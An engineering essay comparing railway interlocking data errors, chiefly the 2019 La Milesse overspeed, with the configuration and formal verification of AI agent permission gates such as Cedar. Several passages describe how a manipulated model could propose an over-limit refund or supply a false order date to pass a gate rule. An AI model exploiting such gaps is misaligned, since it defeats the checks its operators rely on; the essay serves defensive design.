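# Verified gates, unverified configuration: what railway signalling shows about agent permission systems

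## Interlockings, agent gates and the data that configure them

An agent gate is a program that stands between an AI agent and the tools the agent can use. The agent, a language model running in a loop, proposes an action such as a refund or a file deletion, and the gate allows or blocks it by fixed rules. Railways have used a similar device, the interlocking, for much longer. It receives requests to send trains along particular tracks and refuses those that would bring trains into conflict. The earliest interlockings, from 1843, were mechanical, and computers began to take over the work in 1978 (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, 2026). Computer interlockings and agent gates both run the same general program in many places and use separate data for each place to determine what it permits there, an arrangement that matters a great deal for safety.

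### What an interlocking prevents

Points are the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another at a junction. A signal shows the driver whether to stop or proceed. A route is the path from one signal to the next, with every set of points along it in a definite position. *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design* (1996), Morley's doctoral thesis on British signalling, explains that drivers know little about where other trains are, so railways rely on the interlocking for safety and require drivers only to obey signals and speed limits. The signal operator requests routes, and the interlocking must prevent the operator from setting up a conflict by mistake.

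*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) gives two principles common to all signalling systems. A train must never occupy the same space as another train, or as a road vehicle on a level crossing, and points must never move beneath a train. Enforcing either principle requires detecting where the trains are, which British practice does with track circuits. A low voltage is applied across the rails of an insulated section. The wheels of an arriving train short the rails, and the interlocking records the section as occupied when the voltage drops. The voltage also drops if the power supply fails, so this kind of fault stops traffic.

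Morley works through a small layout in which two routes conflict. One starts at signal 2, runs east over two sets of points and along a stretch of track numbered T7, and ends at signal 8. The other starts at signal 9, runs west over the same stretch, and ends at signal 5. Either route is safe on its own. If the operator could set both at the same time, both drivers would have a green light and their trains could meet head-on.

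To request a route, the operator presses a button at the entrance signal and another at the exit signal. The interlocking tests the conditions for that route and discards the request if any of them fails. Otherwise, it locks the route by reserving the track sections and commanding the points to move into position. It then proves the route by checking that the points have moved, that current is flowing through the signal lamps and that the signals on conflicting routes are red. The entrance signal changes to green only after these checks succeed. Once the train has passed, the interlocking releases the sections behind it one by one.

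### One program, many stations

Before computers, engineers built these conditions into relay circuits, which were expensive to install and hard to alter. In the 1980s, British Rail and two signalling suppliers developed Solid State Interlocking (SSI) to replace them. It is still the most widely used computer interlocking on Britain's main lines, according to Iliasov and colleagues, and railways in Belgium, France, India and Australia use it too.

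SSI has two parts, a generic program and the "geographic data" for each station. The generic program is the same in every installation and is only about 20 kilobytes of machine code. Roughly once a second or faster, it reads the state of the track equipment, works out the responses and sends commands to points and signals. The right responses depend on the station's geographic data, which the program interprets line by line. These are the site data, meaning everything that fits the generic product to one place.

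SSI's geographic data consist largely of conditions and commands, and Iliasov and colleagues refer to them as a program. The rule Morley prints for the eastbound route just described has four conditions. The first set of points must be in its "reverse" position or free to move there, the second must be in its "normal" position or free to move there, and track sections T4 and T7 must each have no reservation for conflicting westbound travel. If all four hold, the interlocking sets the route, moves the points and reserves the sections for the eastbound train.

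If an engineer left out the condition on T7, the generic program would still execute the rule correctly as written, but it would grant the eastbound route even with the westbound route already set, because nothing else in the rule concerns westbound traffic on T7. The data for signal 2 will typically still hold it at red until signal 9 is red. However, this protection ends once the westbound train has passed signal 9 and the signal has returned to red behind it, and the protection itself is also part of the geographic data.

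In *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015) deliberately put errors into the configuration data, and nowhere else, in a computer model of Namêche, a small Belgian station with 14 routes. A wrong locking variable on one set of points let the points move under a running train, and one missing lock on a section of route let two trains collide.

This division of labour lets computer engineers examine the generic program once and very thoroughly, while signalling engineers, who know the railway and need not know much about computing, write the data. But somebody has to get the data right again at every station. Nobody can try out every case, since a typical interlocking could reach about 2 to the power of 2,000 states, by Iliasov and colleagues' estimate. The separation between program and data is also incomplete. Morley points out that when a route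 crosses from the territory of one interlocking into the next, part of the protocol by which the two communicate ends up in the site data.

On newer lines that use the European Train Control System (ETCS), equipment on board supervises the train's speed and shows the driver the permitted speed and other signalling information. At ETCS Level 2, the train is in continuous radio contact with the trackside and lineside signals are optional, according to slides from the IET, a British engineering institution. Level 2 also adds another computer at the trackside, the radio block centre (RBC). According to the European Commission's *Subsystems and Constituents of the ERTMS*, the RBC receives position reports from trains and obtains the status of routes from the interlocking. It sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel up to a given point, along with other information the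 train needs.

The site data now include speeds. A checker can look for a missing condition in a route rule because the omission violates a general principle. But a speed of 160 is a well-formed value even where the track allows only 100. In 2019, a wrong speed value passed every check and led to an overspeed at La Milesse, in France.

### The gate in front of an agent

A language model produces text and cannot access a bank account or a database directly. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function with named arguments, and the software around the model runs the function. A gate checks the call before the function runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or "reject". The gate does not use a second language model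 or change the database. If it rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

They also measured what happens without a gate. In a simulated airline help desk, the tools carried out any well-formed call, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbade. The policy existed only as a document that the model was instructed to follow. With a small model as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state and produced no error message. Adding four gates raised the share of tasks done correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, but one gate was badly written, and 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were legitimate.

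Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a commercial gate for general use on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes it as a gateway that intercepts each request from an agent to a tool and evaluates it against the customer's policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the check should be outside the model, which designers should treat as untrusted because its decisions are unpredictable and an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads. The signal operator in a railway control room has the same position in the design, although an operator is a trained person who makes occasional mistakes, whereas a model may be under an attacker's influence.

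Events follow nearly the same order as on the railway. The model proposes a call. The engine, which is the gate's general program and is the same in every deployment, reads the configuration and any facts available to it, then allows or blocks the call. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine in the company's product blocks any call that no rule permits, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules.

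Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. The shop's written policy has one sentence about money: the agent may issue refunds of up to 200 euros, and larger ones go to a member of staff. To apply this, the shop has to write a configuration with several kinds of entries.

- A policy rule states when a call may go through. Here it permits the refund tool if the amount is at most 200.
- An allowlist names what the agent may use or reach at all. This one has three tools on it, for looking up an order, issuing a refund and sending the customer a message.
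- A tool schema describes a tool to the gate: its name, its arguments, their types and its effects. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount, which is a whole number of euros.
- A grant is a permission that the agent actually holds, such as a role or a user's approval. The shop's agent holds an access token for the payment service, with a scope that covers refunds.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the model proposes a refund of 150 euros. The tool is on the allowlist, the arguments fit the schema and the amount is under the limit, so the payment goes out. Another customer persuades the model to propose 450 euros. The engine blocks that call because the amount is over the limit, however convincing the customer was, and the agent can only pass the case to staff. AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses a nearly identical agent, with a refund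 tool, a schema with a single "amount" field in dollars and a one-line rule that permits amounts below 1,000. When the reader sends two test requests, the gate allows a refund of 500 and denies one of 2,000.

The facts available to the engine vary widely between products. Reddy and colleagues let their gates read the airline's database. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, ordinary rules in its gate can use only the call's arguments and the caller's identity, so they cannot compare a refund with what the customer paid unless the price is one of the arguments. A newer type of rule can take earlier calls into account. One AWS example permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour.

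The parts line up as follows.

| Part | Railway with SSI | Agent gate | The shop's refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Generic program | The gate's general program | Same program as in any other shop |
| Rules behind the data | Signalling principles, such as no points moving beneath a train | The organisation's written policy | Refunds of up to 200 euros |
| Site data | Geographic data | Configuration: policy rules, allowlists, tool schemas, grants | The limit of 200, three tools and their schemas, the payment token |
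| Facts | Track circuits, position of points, current in signal lamps | Arguments, caller's identity, and in some gates database records or earlier calls | Order number, amount, customer's identity |
| Operator | Signal operator, who requests routes | Model, which proposes calls | The customer-service model |

Two of these rows match less well than they appear to. A track circuit measures something, and the operator who wants the route has no influence on the reading. The amount of a refund comes from the model, the very party that the gate is there to restrain. (The customer's identity is a better fact, provided that it comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter.)

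The other weak match concerns the people around the system. Staff at an SSI control centre have a technician's console on which they can bar a route or hold a set of points, for instance during track repairs, and Morley describes it as a means of adding restrictions. People who work with agents, by contrast, often add permissions as they go. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the surrounding program rather than the model enforces allow, ask and deny rules. When the program prompts the user to approve a command, the user can also approve all similar commands in future. For a shell command, the program saves that approval in a settings file as a lasting rule that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A busy programmer can thus change the agent's equivalent of the site data.

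### Verification, validation and the safety integrity level

Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a step of the work was done correctly against its input, from validation, which checks the result against the original requirement. On the British railway, engineers write geographic data using control tables, which list the conditions under which each signal may clear. Comparing the data with the control table is verification. If the table lacks the condition on T7, the data will still match it, and only a comparison with what the junction is supposed to do will reveal the omission. Morley reports that control tables are so hard to get right that some railways have stopped using them as specifications.

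AWS's own manual contains a small example of the same gap. *Understanding Cedar policies* states the requirement as a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the rule beneath it permits only amounts smaller than 500, so the gate refuses a refund of exactly $500. The explanation printed under the rule also gives the limit as "less than $500", so someone who checked the rule against it would find nothing wrong. This error is on the safe side and only inconveniences a customer, but the opposite error is just as easy to make.

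The safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how much confidence a safety function requires, on a scale from 1 to 4, with 4 the highest. It also affects how engineers must work. The European guideline EN 50128, first in force in 2001, already included formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) among its techniques for software at the highest level, and ter Beek and colleagues find that its successor, EN 50716, does the same. A high SIL places demands on the function and the process that produces it, but it is not evidence that a particular speed in a data file is correct.

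Agent gates are starting to get engines of comparable rigour. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents one whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, although such proofs do not cover their own assumptions. If the engine is sound and does exactly what its configuration directs, where can a dangerous permission still come from?

The refund agent's configuration could go wrong in several ways. Someone could enter the limit as 2000 instead of 200. The schema could give the amount in cents, with a limit of 20,000, while the payment service takes amounts in euros. Someone could add a fourth tool, which issues store credit, to the allowlist without setting a limit for it. The payment token could allow transfers as well as refunds. A customer could get 200 euros twice for the same order, because the rule checks one call at a time and the written policy doesn't mention a total.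 Or the configuration could be correct, but the running gate could still have last month's version.

The facts can also be wrong. One Agenra rule lets an agent send a report only to an address from a designated directory. Shivakumar and colleagues concede that a compromised directory can supply the wrong address, in which case the gate applies its rule correctly but the report goes to the wrong person.

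## A wrong speed value that passed every check: La Milesse, 2019

On 22 December 2019, a French high-speed train crossed a set of points at La Milesse, near Le Mans, at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100. The driver had obeyed the signalling, which showed a maximum of 170 on the cab display. *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), by BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents, found no fault in the generic product, the radio block centre (RBC). The RBC had sent the train an incorrect speed from its site data.

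### The overspeed and its discovery

The train was TGV 8055 from Paris to Rennes, on a line that opened in July 2017 for speeds of up to 320 km/h. A train ahead had stopped with a radio fault, so the signallers sent TGV 8055 round it on the neighbouring track, which it had to reach by a crossover (two sets of points linking parallel tracks). The driver slowed to 165 km/h and let the train coast.

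The driver noticed the suspension working hard. In the rear half of the train, a conductor had to grab a rail and the barman fell but was unhurt. Engineers at the train operator later calculated how close the train had come to overturning, using a value that the European norm recommends keeping below 1. It is 0.2 at 100 km/h and briefly reached 0.7 at 165 km/h. The maintenance company found no damage to the track or the train.

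The error was found almost by accident. Nobody on board had felt in danger, and the rules for an abnormal jolt allow staff only to stop the train at once or do nothing. The next day, the driver mentioned the odd ride to a supervisor, who happened to know the line's maintenance staff from a joint exercise and sent them an informal email. The email named the wrong crossover, because the supervisor knew of only one in the area with a limit of 170. The maintenance staff found nothing wrong there, so they checked the route the train had actually taken. They found a speed of 170 in RBC 1's data for a crossover with a limit of 100, and the signallers stopped using that crossover the same afternoon.

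The wrong value had been in service for almost two and a half years. Most trains on the line use TVM, an older French signalling system whose separate data had the right speed. TGV 8055 was very likely the first train under ETCS to take this crossover, so the years without an incident were no evidence that the value was right.

### Three exceptions

Crossovers on French high-speed lines normally have a limit of 170 km/h. This line was also meant to take freight trains around Le Mans. Because freight trains seldom exceed 100 km/h, two crossovers on the bypass had points with a limit of 100 km/h. A third crossover, near Rennes, had a limit of 80 km/h.

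Hitachi Rail STS supplied the line's four RBCs, a standard product already in service on the high-speed line to eastern France. To prepare the site data, one operator spent a month of eight-hour days copying the paper signalling plans by hand into a file called COTAGE. A software tool then generated the data for each RBC from that file. The plans gave 100 for the crossover at La Milesse, but the operator typed 170 there, as well as for the other freight crossover and the one near Rennes. BEA-TT does not explain these errors, but they occurred at the only three exceptions, which suggests habit rather than chance.

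### Two checkers who expected 170

Two checkers then went through the file in turn, ticking off the entries against the plans, and both let the 170 through. A third checker, who did not work on La Milesse, noticed the wrong speed at the other freight crossover and again near Rennes, and Hitachi corrected both entries.

Hitachi was equipping three high-speed lines at once and its usual checkers were busy on the other two, so it borrowed experienced signalling engineers from the team that checked interlocking data. They were new to ETCS and had two days of training and two weeks alongside experienced colleagues. One of them told the investigators that nobody wondered about the points, because on a high-speed line "they are all at 170". The team had not realised that freight trains would run there. The checker could no longer remember whether the checks were meant to include speed limits.

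This checker had also thought of the work as a first round of debugging and assumed that later tests would catch anything missed. The checker was surprised that an error could get past all of them.

The colleague who had caught the same error twice could have prevented this by mentioning it. Hitachi had no procedure for sharing such discoveries, and nobody raised them at the coordination meetings. BEA-TT calls this kind of error a precursor. Someone who finds the usual value where an unusual one belongs should check whether the same error occurs elsewhere, and on this line only one other crossover remained to check.

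### Later checks against the wrong file

Once the two checkers had finished, Hitachi treated COTAGE as a reference for the rest of the work. A subcontractor made another double check by hand, this time of the speeds in the configuration file that the software tool had generated. Its staff could compare them with either the paper plans or COTAGE, which was much easier to read. At La Milesse, both values they compared were 170. Automated tests then compared the tool's final output with the configuration file that the subcontractor had approved, and these values also matched.

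These checks could catch a tool that garbled a value along the way. But they compared each step only with the step before it, so no number of them could find an error in the first file.

Hitachi next ran the RBC on a test platform with simulated trains and interlockings. This was the best remaining chance to catch the error, because a separate team ran the tests and had written them from the signalling plans. However, the tests checked how the RBC behaved as conditions changed. For the route over the crossover, they confirmed that the RBC sent the train the speed stored at the right place in its data. Nobody compared that speed with the plan, apparently because the team assumed fixed values were already correct.

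The tests on the track did not cover speed limits either. CLERE, the company that designed and built the line, used them mainly to try out the transitions between signalling systems. One run, on 25 April 2017, was still supposed to take the crossover at La Milesse under ETCS at full speed, in the opposite direction. The crew knew about the line's special limits, and BEA-TT thinks it reasonable to suppose they would have noticed either the 170 on the display or the rough ride. But for operational reasons the train stayed on the same track throughout. None of the reports on the run mentions the change, and nobody formally told CLERE. The investigators found similar omissions in several other test reports.

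Several people told the investigators that it would be unrealistic to test every combination of signalling conditions. BEA-TT accepts this for test runs on the track but calls it dangerous and unacceptable as a general attitude. The objection also doesn't apply to the permitted speed over a crossover, which is a single number on a single plan. Comparing every such number with its plan once is tedious, but the effort grows only in proportion to the number of values, not the number of combinations.

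### What the independent assessor looked at

An independent safety assessor judges whether a supplier's process complies with the standards and whether the supplier has followed it, but does not repeat the checking. The assessor on this line was CERTIFER, a French certification company. It also carried out the other legally required assessments, for the line's owner and builder as well as for Hitachi.

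CERTIFER audited Hitachi's verification unit, met the checkers and their supervisor, and judged the checkers qualified and experienced. It found no departures from the requirements and concluded that the process was good enough for SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. It later told the investigators that the speeds should have been free of errors after the platform tests.

BEA-TT disagrees with that conclusion. In its view, SIL 4 requires someone to validate every signalling function against the document that defines the need, and nobody did this for the speeds. For component failures, the standard also allows at most one dangerous event per billion hours of operation, or about one in 114,000 years. A typing error is present from the first day, so it is not a failure of this kind and the limit doesn't measure its risk.

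The national safety authority approved the line in May 2017. It worked from documents, sampled 5 to 10% of the hazard register and left the preparation of RBC data to the assessor.

Everyone had a reason to believe that someone else was validating the speeds. The checker counted on later tests, while the platform testers apparently counted on the checkers. CLERE expected earlier stages to have validated the values, CERTIFER relied on the platform tests, and the safety authority relied on CERTIFER. But anyone who had followed one speed through the whole process would have seen that no step validated it.

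### Three pairs of eyes

French railway engineers have a rule of thumb for human work on safety systems, "three pairs of eyes". One person does the work, another verifies it and a third validates it. The rule fits the V-shaped life cycle that BEA-TT attributes to the European standard EN 50126. On the way down the V, engineers turn a need into plans, then detailed designs and finally a product. On the way up, they test the product at each level against the document written at that level on the way down. The third person works on the way up, and so starts from the plans, not from what the first two people produced. The 170 at La Milesse got past more than three people, but none of them had the task of validating it against the plans.

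EN 50126 covers the whole system, and EN 50128 covered the software when Hitachi prepared the data. EN 50716, published in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), has since replaced EN 50128. CENELEC gave its members until 30 October 2026 to withdraw national standards that conflict with EN 50716. One chapter of the new standard covers application data, which this comparison calls site data.

The supplier must write a plan for preparing the data, including verification and validation to ensure that the data are complete, correct, and compatible with each other and with the generic product. For safety-related software, the supplier must also carry out a failure analysis of the preparation process, including its tools and procedures. In this case, an honest analysis would have shown that if the operator typed a wrong speed and both checkers missed it, no later step was sure to find the error.

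The people who verify or validate must not be those who specified, designed or implemented the work. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator must not report to the project manager either. An assessor, who needs to be organisationally independent of the project team, then assesses the supplier's process for developing the data. CENELEC says the roles are separated to protect people who make safety judgements from commercial and social pressure, and to make it less likely that people in different roles suffer from "the same misconceptions". At La Milesse, the operator and the checkers had separate roles and no contact with each other. They could still share a misconception, because all of them knew what speed a crossover on a French high-speed line usually has.

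The standard leaves some room for interpretation. BEA-TT concluded that the standards of the time required every parameter to be validated, yet CERTIFER applied the same standards and approved a process that did not validate them all. EN 50716 requires correct data, but its chapter on application data does not explicitly require a person or a program to compare each value with the original plan. It also allows the supplier to check the tools that produce the data instead of the data themselves. That makes sense if a tool derives the data from a trusted digital source, but it would not help when a person types them in.

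CENELEC also distinguishes application data, typically parameter values and descriptions of objects, from application software, which determines how the system responds to its inputs. Application software must meet the same requirements as any other software. An agent gate's configuration contains both kinds. The shop's limit of 200 euros is a parameter, but a policy rule with several conditions is closer to a program and would deserve to be held to the stricter software requirements.

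### How many errors two checkers leave behind

BEA-TT gives the number of errors each checker found in the typed data for two of the four RBCs. These counts allow a rough estimate of how many errors both checkers missed. The calculation is the author's, not the investigators'.

Suppose the file starts with N errors and each checker finds any given error with the same probability p. On average, the first checker finds n1 = pN errors, and the second checker works on the remainder and finds n2 = p(1 − p)N. Then n2/n1 = 1 − p, so the two counts give p. The number of errors that both miss is (1 − p)²N, which equals n2²/(n1 − n2). Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a stretch of stream by netting it twice.

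| | RBC 1 | RBC 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the first checker found (n1) | 23 | 43 |
| Errors the second checker found (n2) | 10 | 11 |
| Estimated chance of finding an error in one pass (p) | 57% | 74% |
| Estimated errors at the start (N) | 40.7 | 57.8 |
| Estimated errors left after both passes | 7.7 | 3.8 |

By this estimate, the data for RBC 1 still contained about 7.7 errors after two people had checked them. The counts are small and the standard error is about as large as the estimate, so it is only a warning, but it was available long before the line opened. If a second check finds almost half as many errors as the first, a third is worth doing.

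The formula is unreliable when the checkers share an assumption. A checker who assumes that all crossovers have a limit of 170 will almost certainly miss a wrong 170, and so will a second checker who assumes the same, so such errors hardly appear in either count. If the first checker finds 20 errors elsewhere in a file and the second finds none, the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining errors, however many wrong speeds both have overlooked. The estimate can also be too high if the second checker is more thorough than the first, because finding more errors raises the estimate even though fewer remain.

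After the incident, Hitachi checked the data of all four RBCs again and found no new errors, so the speed at La Milesse is the only error known to have remained in RBC 1. Later steps may have removed other errors before the line opened, for instance where the subcontractor's staff chose to work from the plans, but BEA-TT does not report what those steps found. The estimate may also have been too high. In either case, the formula cannot count errors of the kind that remained.

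### What changed afterwards

Hitachi extended its new check to the speed limits on every French high-speed line with ETCS, and to all parameters that the platform tests had not validated. Again it found nothing new. It also now requires the subcontractor to check the speeds against the paper documents instead of COTAGE. The company was considering asking for the plans in digital form to avoid retyping altogether.

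The correction at La Milesse consisted of two lines of data, which Hitachi loaded into RBC 1 on 7 May 2020 after a lengthy procedure that included a review by CERTIFER. When BEA-TT wrote its report, nobody had yet ridden in a cab to check whether the display now showed 100, and BEA-TT invited the line's owner to do so.

It also made four recommendations. Hitachi should revise its process so that an error missed in one check cannot spread through the later ones, set up a procedure for following up precursors, and study formal methods, which let a machine check a whole data set against mathematical rules. CERTIFER should revise how it assesses validation.

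EPSF, the national safety authority, still listed all four as open at the end of 2025 in its follow-up table, *Suivi des actions mises en oeuvre par les acteurs du système ferroviaire*. Hitachi had reported that it had revised its process and updated the verification plans for two lines, with a third to follow by early 2022. It said it would study formal methods in future projects. CERTIFER had written internal guidance on assessing how suppliers prepare parameters. But EPSF had received no news since October 2021. It planned to send a last reminder in 2026, which a year earlier it had planned for 2025, and then close the files.

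The companies may have acted, but nobody has sent the authority proof that they finished. In the same table, EPSF closed a recommendation about a level crossing in Nevers because it had heard nothing and presumed that the town had done the work. The town may well have done it, but this is again an assumption that somebody else has acted.

### Reviewing a gate's configuration

The incident suggests how to review the configuration of an agent gate, though a single case cannot show how common such errors are. In the online shop from the previous section, which has a refund limit of 200 euros, one person writes the configuration, a second compares every entry with the written policy, and a third validates the result by testing what the gate permits.

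Both reviewers need to work from the policy itself. A comment above the rule, a change request or a summary by the person who wrote the configuration may be easier to read, as COTAGE was, but it may repeat the mistake, as the explanation in the AWS manual did.

The tests need their own copy of the expected values. The validator should take the 200-euro limit from the policy, request refunds of 200 and 201 euros, and check that the gate allows the first and blocks the second. A test that reads the limit from the configuration and checks that the gate blocks a refund one euro higher would pass even if someone had typed 2000 instead of 200. Such a test resembles the platform tests at La Milesse, which confirmed that the RBC sent the stored speed.

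Every value needs this treatment, including the values for tools the agent seldom uses, because months without an incident may only mean that the agent has not made a call that uses the value. Nobody can test every sequence of calls an agent might make, but one configuration usually has few enough limits, addresses, tools and permissions to list. For each entry, the list should give the policy sentence that justifies it, the person who compared the two and the test that used the value. If no sentence in the policy justifies an entry, the reviewers should ask why it is there. The list should also record any planned test that did not take place.

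Reviewers should pool the errors they find during the review. If one finds that a tool takes amounts in cents while its limit is in euros, someone should check every other amount in the configuration that same day. It also helps to list exceptions at the start, such as the one tool with a lower limit than the rest, because habit is most likely to produce a wrong value there.

Two reviewers can also work in parallel without seeing each other's results, so neither relies on the other. The overlap between their findings gives another estimate of how many errors both missed. If the first reviewer alone finds three errors, the second alone finds two, and both find another three, the estimate is 3 × 2 / 3, or two missed errors. This also assumes that the reviewers do not share blind spots, so a member of staff who handles refunds and an engineer who knows the payment service are a better pair than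 two engineers from the same team, and probably a much better pair than two copies of the same language model.

Finally, somebody from outside the team should pick a few values, preferably unusual ones, and trace each from the policy to the test that validated it. An assessor who had traced the speed value for the La Milesse crossover would have found two ticks marking checks against the plan, then a series of checks against copies.

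## Stating what the proof covers and what it leaves to be checked

The RBC at La Milesse did what its data specified, so even a complete proof of its program would not have changed the speed it sent to the train. Several agent gates now come with proofs, but "verified" means something different for almost every one. Anyone who relies on such a gate should write down exactly what its proof establishes and what else must be true for the gate to prevent harm.

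### The theorem and five further conditions

Let E be the engine and c a configuration. Let x be a tool call together with the facts that the engine receives about it. E(c, x) is the engine's decision, allow or block, and M(c, x) is the decision that c specifies under the documented meaning of its rules. A full proof of the engine would have this form:

For every c that meets the assumptions A(c), and for every x, E(c, x) = M(c, x).

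The proof shows that the engine does what its configuration specifies, provided that the configuration meets certain assumptions, such as that its rules mention only arguments that exist in the tool schemas. It covers every such configuration and every call, which testing cannot do. But it holds whether the refund limit is set to 200 euros or 2,000, so the limit itself has to be checked separately.

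Safety needs five more things.

1. The configuration c meets the assumptions A.
2. The behaviour that c specifies satisfies the safety requirement R, so M(c, x) is "allow" only if x satisfies R.
3. The requirement R covers the real hazards.
4. The facts in x are true.
5. The running configuration is c, the one that somebody approved.

Suppose the gate allows a refund. If the gate is running the approved configuration and that configuration meets the assumptions, the theorem shows that c permits the refund. Since c permits only what satisfies R, the refund as described in x satisfies R. If that description is true, the actual refund satisfies R too, and if R covers the hazards, the refund does no harm. If any of these conditions fails, the argument doesn't show that the refund is harmless.

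At La Milesse, the typed value of 170 did not match the requirement. A limit of 2000 in the shop's configuration would be the same kind of error. Two refunds of 200 euros for one order would satisfy the written policy, so in that case the requirement itself is at fault. The theorem also covers only the program it describes and the calls that reach it. Somebody still has to show that this is the program deployed and that the agent has no other route to the tools.

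### What the B method proves about signalling software

Railway suppliers have used proofs of this kind since the 1990s, mostly with the B method, which the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial devised. In a small invented example of how the method works, a program on board a train must apply the emergency brake when the train is going too fast.

The engineer starts with a specification in set theory and logic. The specification defines the program's variables, the conditions that must always hold and the result that each operation must achieve, but not how to achieve it. Here it might require the brake to be on at the end of each cycle if the train's speed exceeds the lowest limit on any section of track under the train.

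The next step is refinement, in which the engineer writes a more concrete version of the specification. This version might go through the sections one by one and store the lowest limit so far. A software tool then generates proof obligations, which are formulas that must all be true for the concrete version never to do anything the specification rules out. An automatic prover settles most of them, and people guide it through the rest.

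The engineer repeats this until every step is definite enough for a computer to carry out. The final version is written in B0, a restricted part of the language, and a code generator translates it into an ordinary programming language, usually Ada.

In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020) describe an automatic train pilot with 23,000 proof obligations, 83% of which were proved automatically. They deliberately keep the specification abstract and different from the final algorithm, because otherwise the proof would only compare the algorithm with a copy of itself.

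The proof shows that the B0 program does only what the specification allows. In the example, the speed limits come from a table of site data, and the proof treats them as arbitrary numbers of the right type. If someone enters 170 where the track allows 100, every proof obligation still holds.

The proof rests on several other assumptions. According to Lecomte and colleagues, software developed with B cannot reach SIL 4 by itself, because the hardware can fail and somebody has to write a sound specification for the whole system. The code generator could also introduce an error. The prover could accept a false formula if one of its rules were false. Engineers on the train pilot added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover, and people had to prove 15% of those by hand.

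The best-known result comes from line 14 of the Paris metro, a driverless line that opened in October 1998 with about 86,000 lines of Ada generated from B. Nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in testing or in more than 20 years of service, according to Lecomte and colleagues. Ter Beek and colleagues report that the developers relied on proof instead of unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) for the safety-critical parts. Lecomte works for ClearSy, the company behind the main B tool, and co-wrote both papers, so these are not independent accounts. The record is still exceptional for software of that size.

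The problems that did appear were between the software's specification and the railway. Ter Beek and colleagues give the example of Urbalis 400, a train control system by Alstom. B had ensured that its trackside controller software conformed to its specification, but could not guarantee that the specified algorithm met the safety goals of the whole system. Engineers had to build a second model in Event-B, an extension of B to whole systems, to relate the actual positions of trains to the protected zones that the software calculated. On Octys, a control system for the Paris metro, trying to write the safety argument formally often exposed gaps and unstated assumptions.

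### Cedar: a proved model and a tested engine

Customers of AWS's gate write their rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS developed Cedar's engine. The team first wrote a readable model of the engine, about 1,700 lines long, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. This model serves as Cedar's specification. The production engine is a separate program of about 15,700 lines, written in Rust.

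The team proved seven properties of the Lean model. Three of them cover the two basic principles of AWS's gate, that a forbid rule overrides any permit rule and that nothing goes through without a permit rule. The other four are:

- The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
- The model can leave out rules that its selection procedure finds irrelevant without changing the decision.
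- A rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
- Every function finishes.

The seven theorems are about the Lean model, which is M in the notation above. Nobody has proved that E(c, x) = M(c, x) for the Rust engine. Instead, the team runs both programs on millions of random inputs every day and investigates any difference, which gives strong evidence that the programs agree but doesn't prove it.

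Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, including an endless loop that random testing had missed. Random testing found 21 more, including one in the Lean model rather than the Rust code: the model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed: two in the part that evaluates rules, two in the validator and five in parsers and programming interfaces. One affected the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, which is central to access control. The developers have fixed them all.

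Two vulnerabilities from 2026 were in code that connects applications to the engine. NVD's *CVE-2026-49473*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns a component that translates web requests into Cedar actions. It matched each request by its full address, including the part after the question mark, but the web server chose what to run from the path alone, so the component could misidentify what the server would run. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) describes a flaw in the Java version of Cedar, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. When that version passed data to the Rust engine, a plain record could be confused with an entity, such as a user. In both cases, even a perfect engine could have made the wrong decision because it received incorrect information.

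Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation, such as one that refers to "pwner" where the data have "owner". Ignoring a permit rule at worst blocks a legitimate call, but ignoring a forbid rule may allow a call that should have been blocked, if some other rule permits it. The validator catches this misspelling, provided that someone runs it with the right schema and that the requests conform to that schema.

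Even then, the theorem about the validator covers only type errors. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) names arithmetic overflow as another source. A rule that forbids a refund if 100 times the amount exceeds 20,000 could be skipped if the amount is so large that the multiplication overflows. The shop can avoid this by putting its limit in a permit rule, where any error blocks the refund.

Torlak also gives a good model for writing down A. One theorem in the paper covers a tool that checks whether a set of Cedar rules denies every request. If the rules and data are well formed, the solver is correct and the tool reports success, then the rules deny every well-formed request of the kind under examination. The paper defines "well formed" exactly: every user or object that the rules or data mention exists in the data, and no group contains itself, even indirectly. The solver is an outside program that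 Torlak labels as trusted but has not proved correct.

### What agent products add to Cedar

The theorems about Cedar still hold inside AWS's gate, but the gateway around the engine supplies the facts that the rules are applied to. In one AWS example, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, and AWS concludes that the gate will deny every such refund. But the rule takes the order date from the arguments of the tool call, which the model writes. If the model gives last week's date for an order from last year, the rule won't block the refund.

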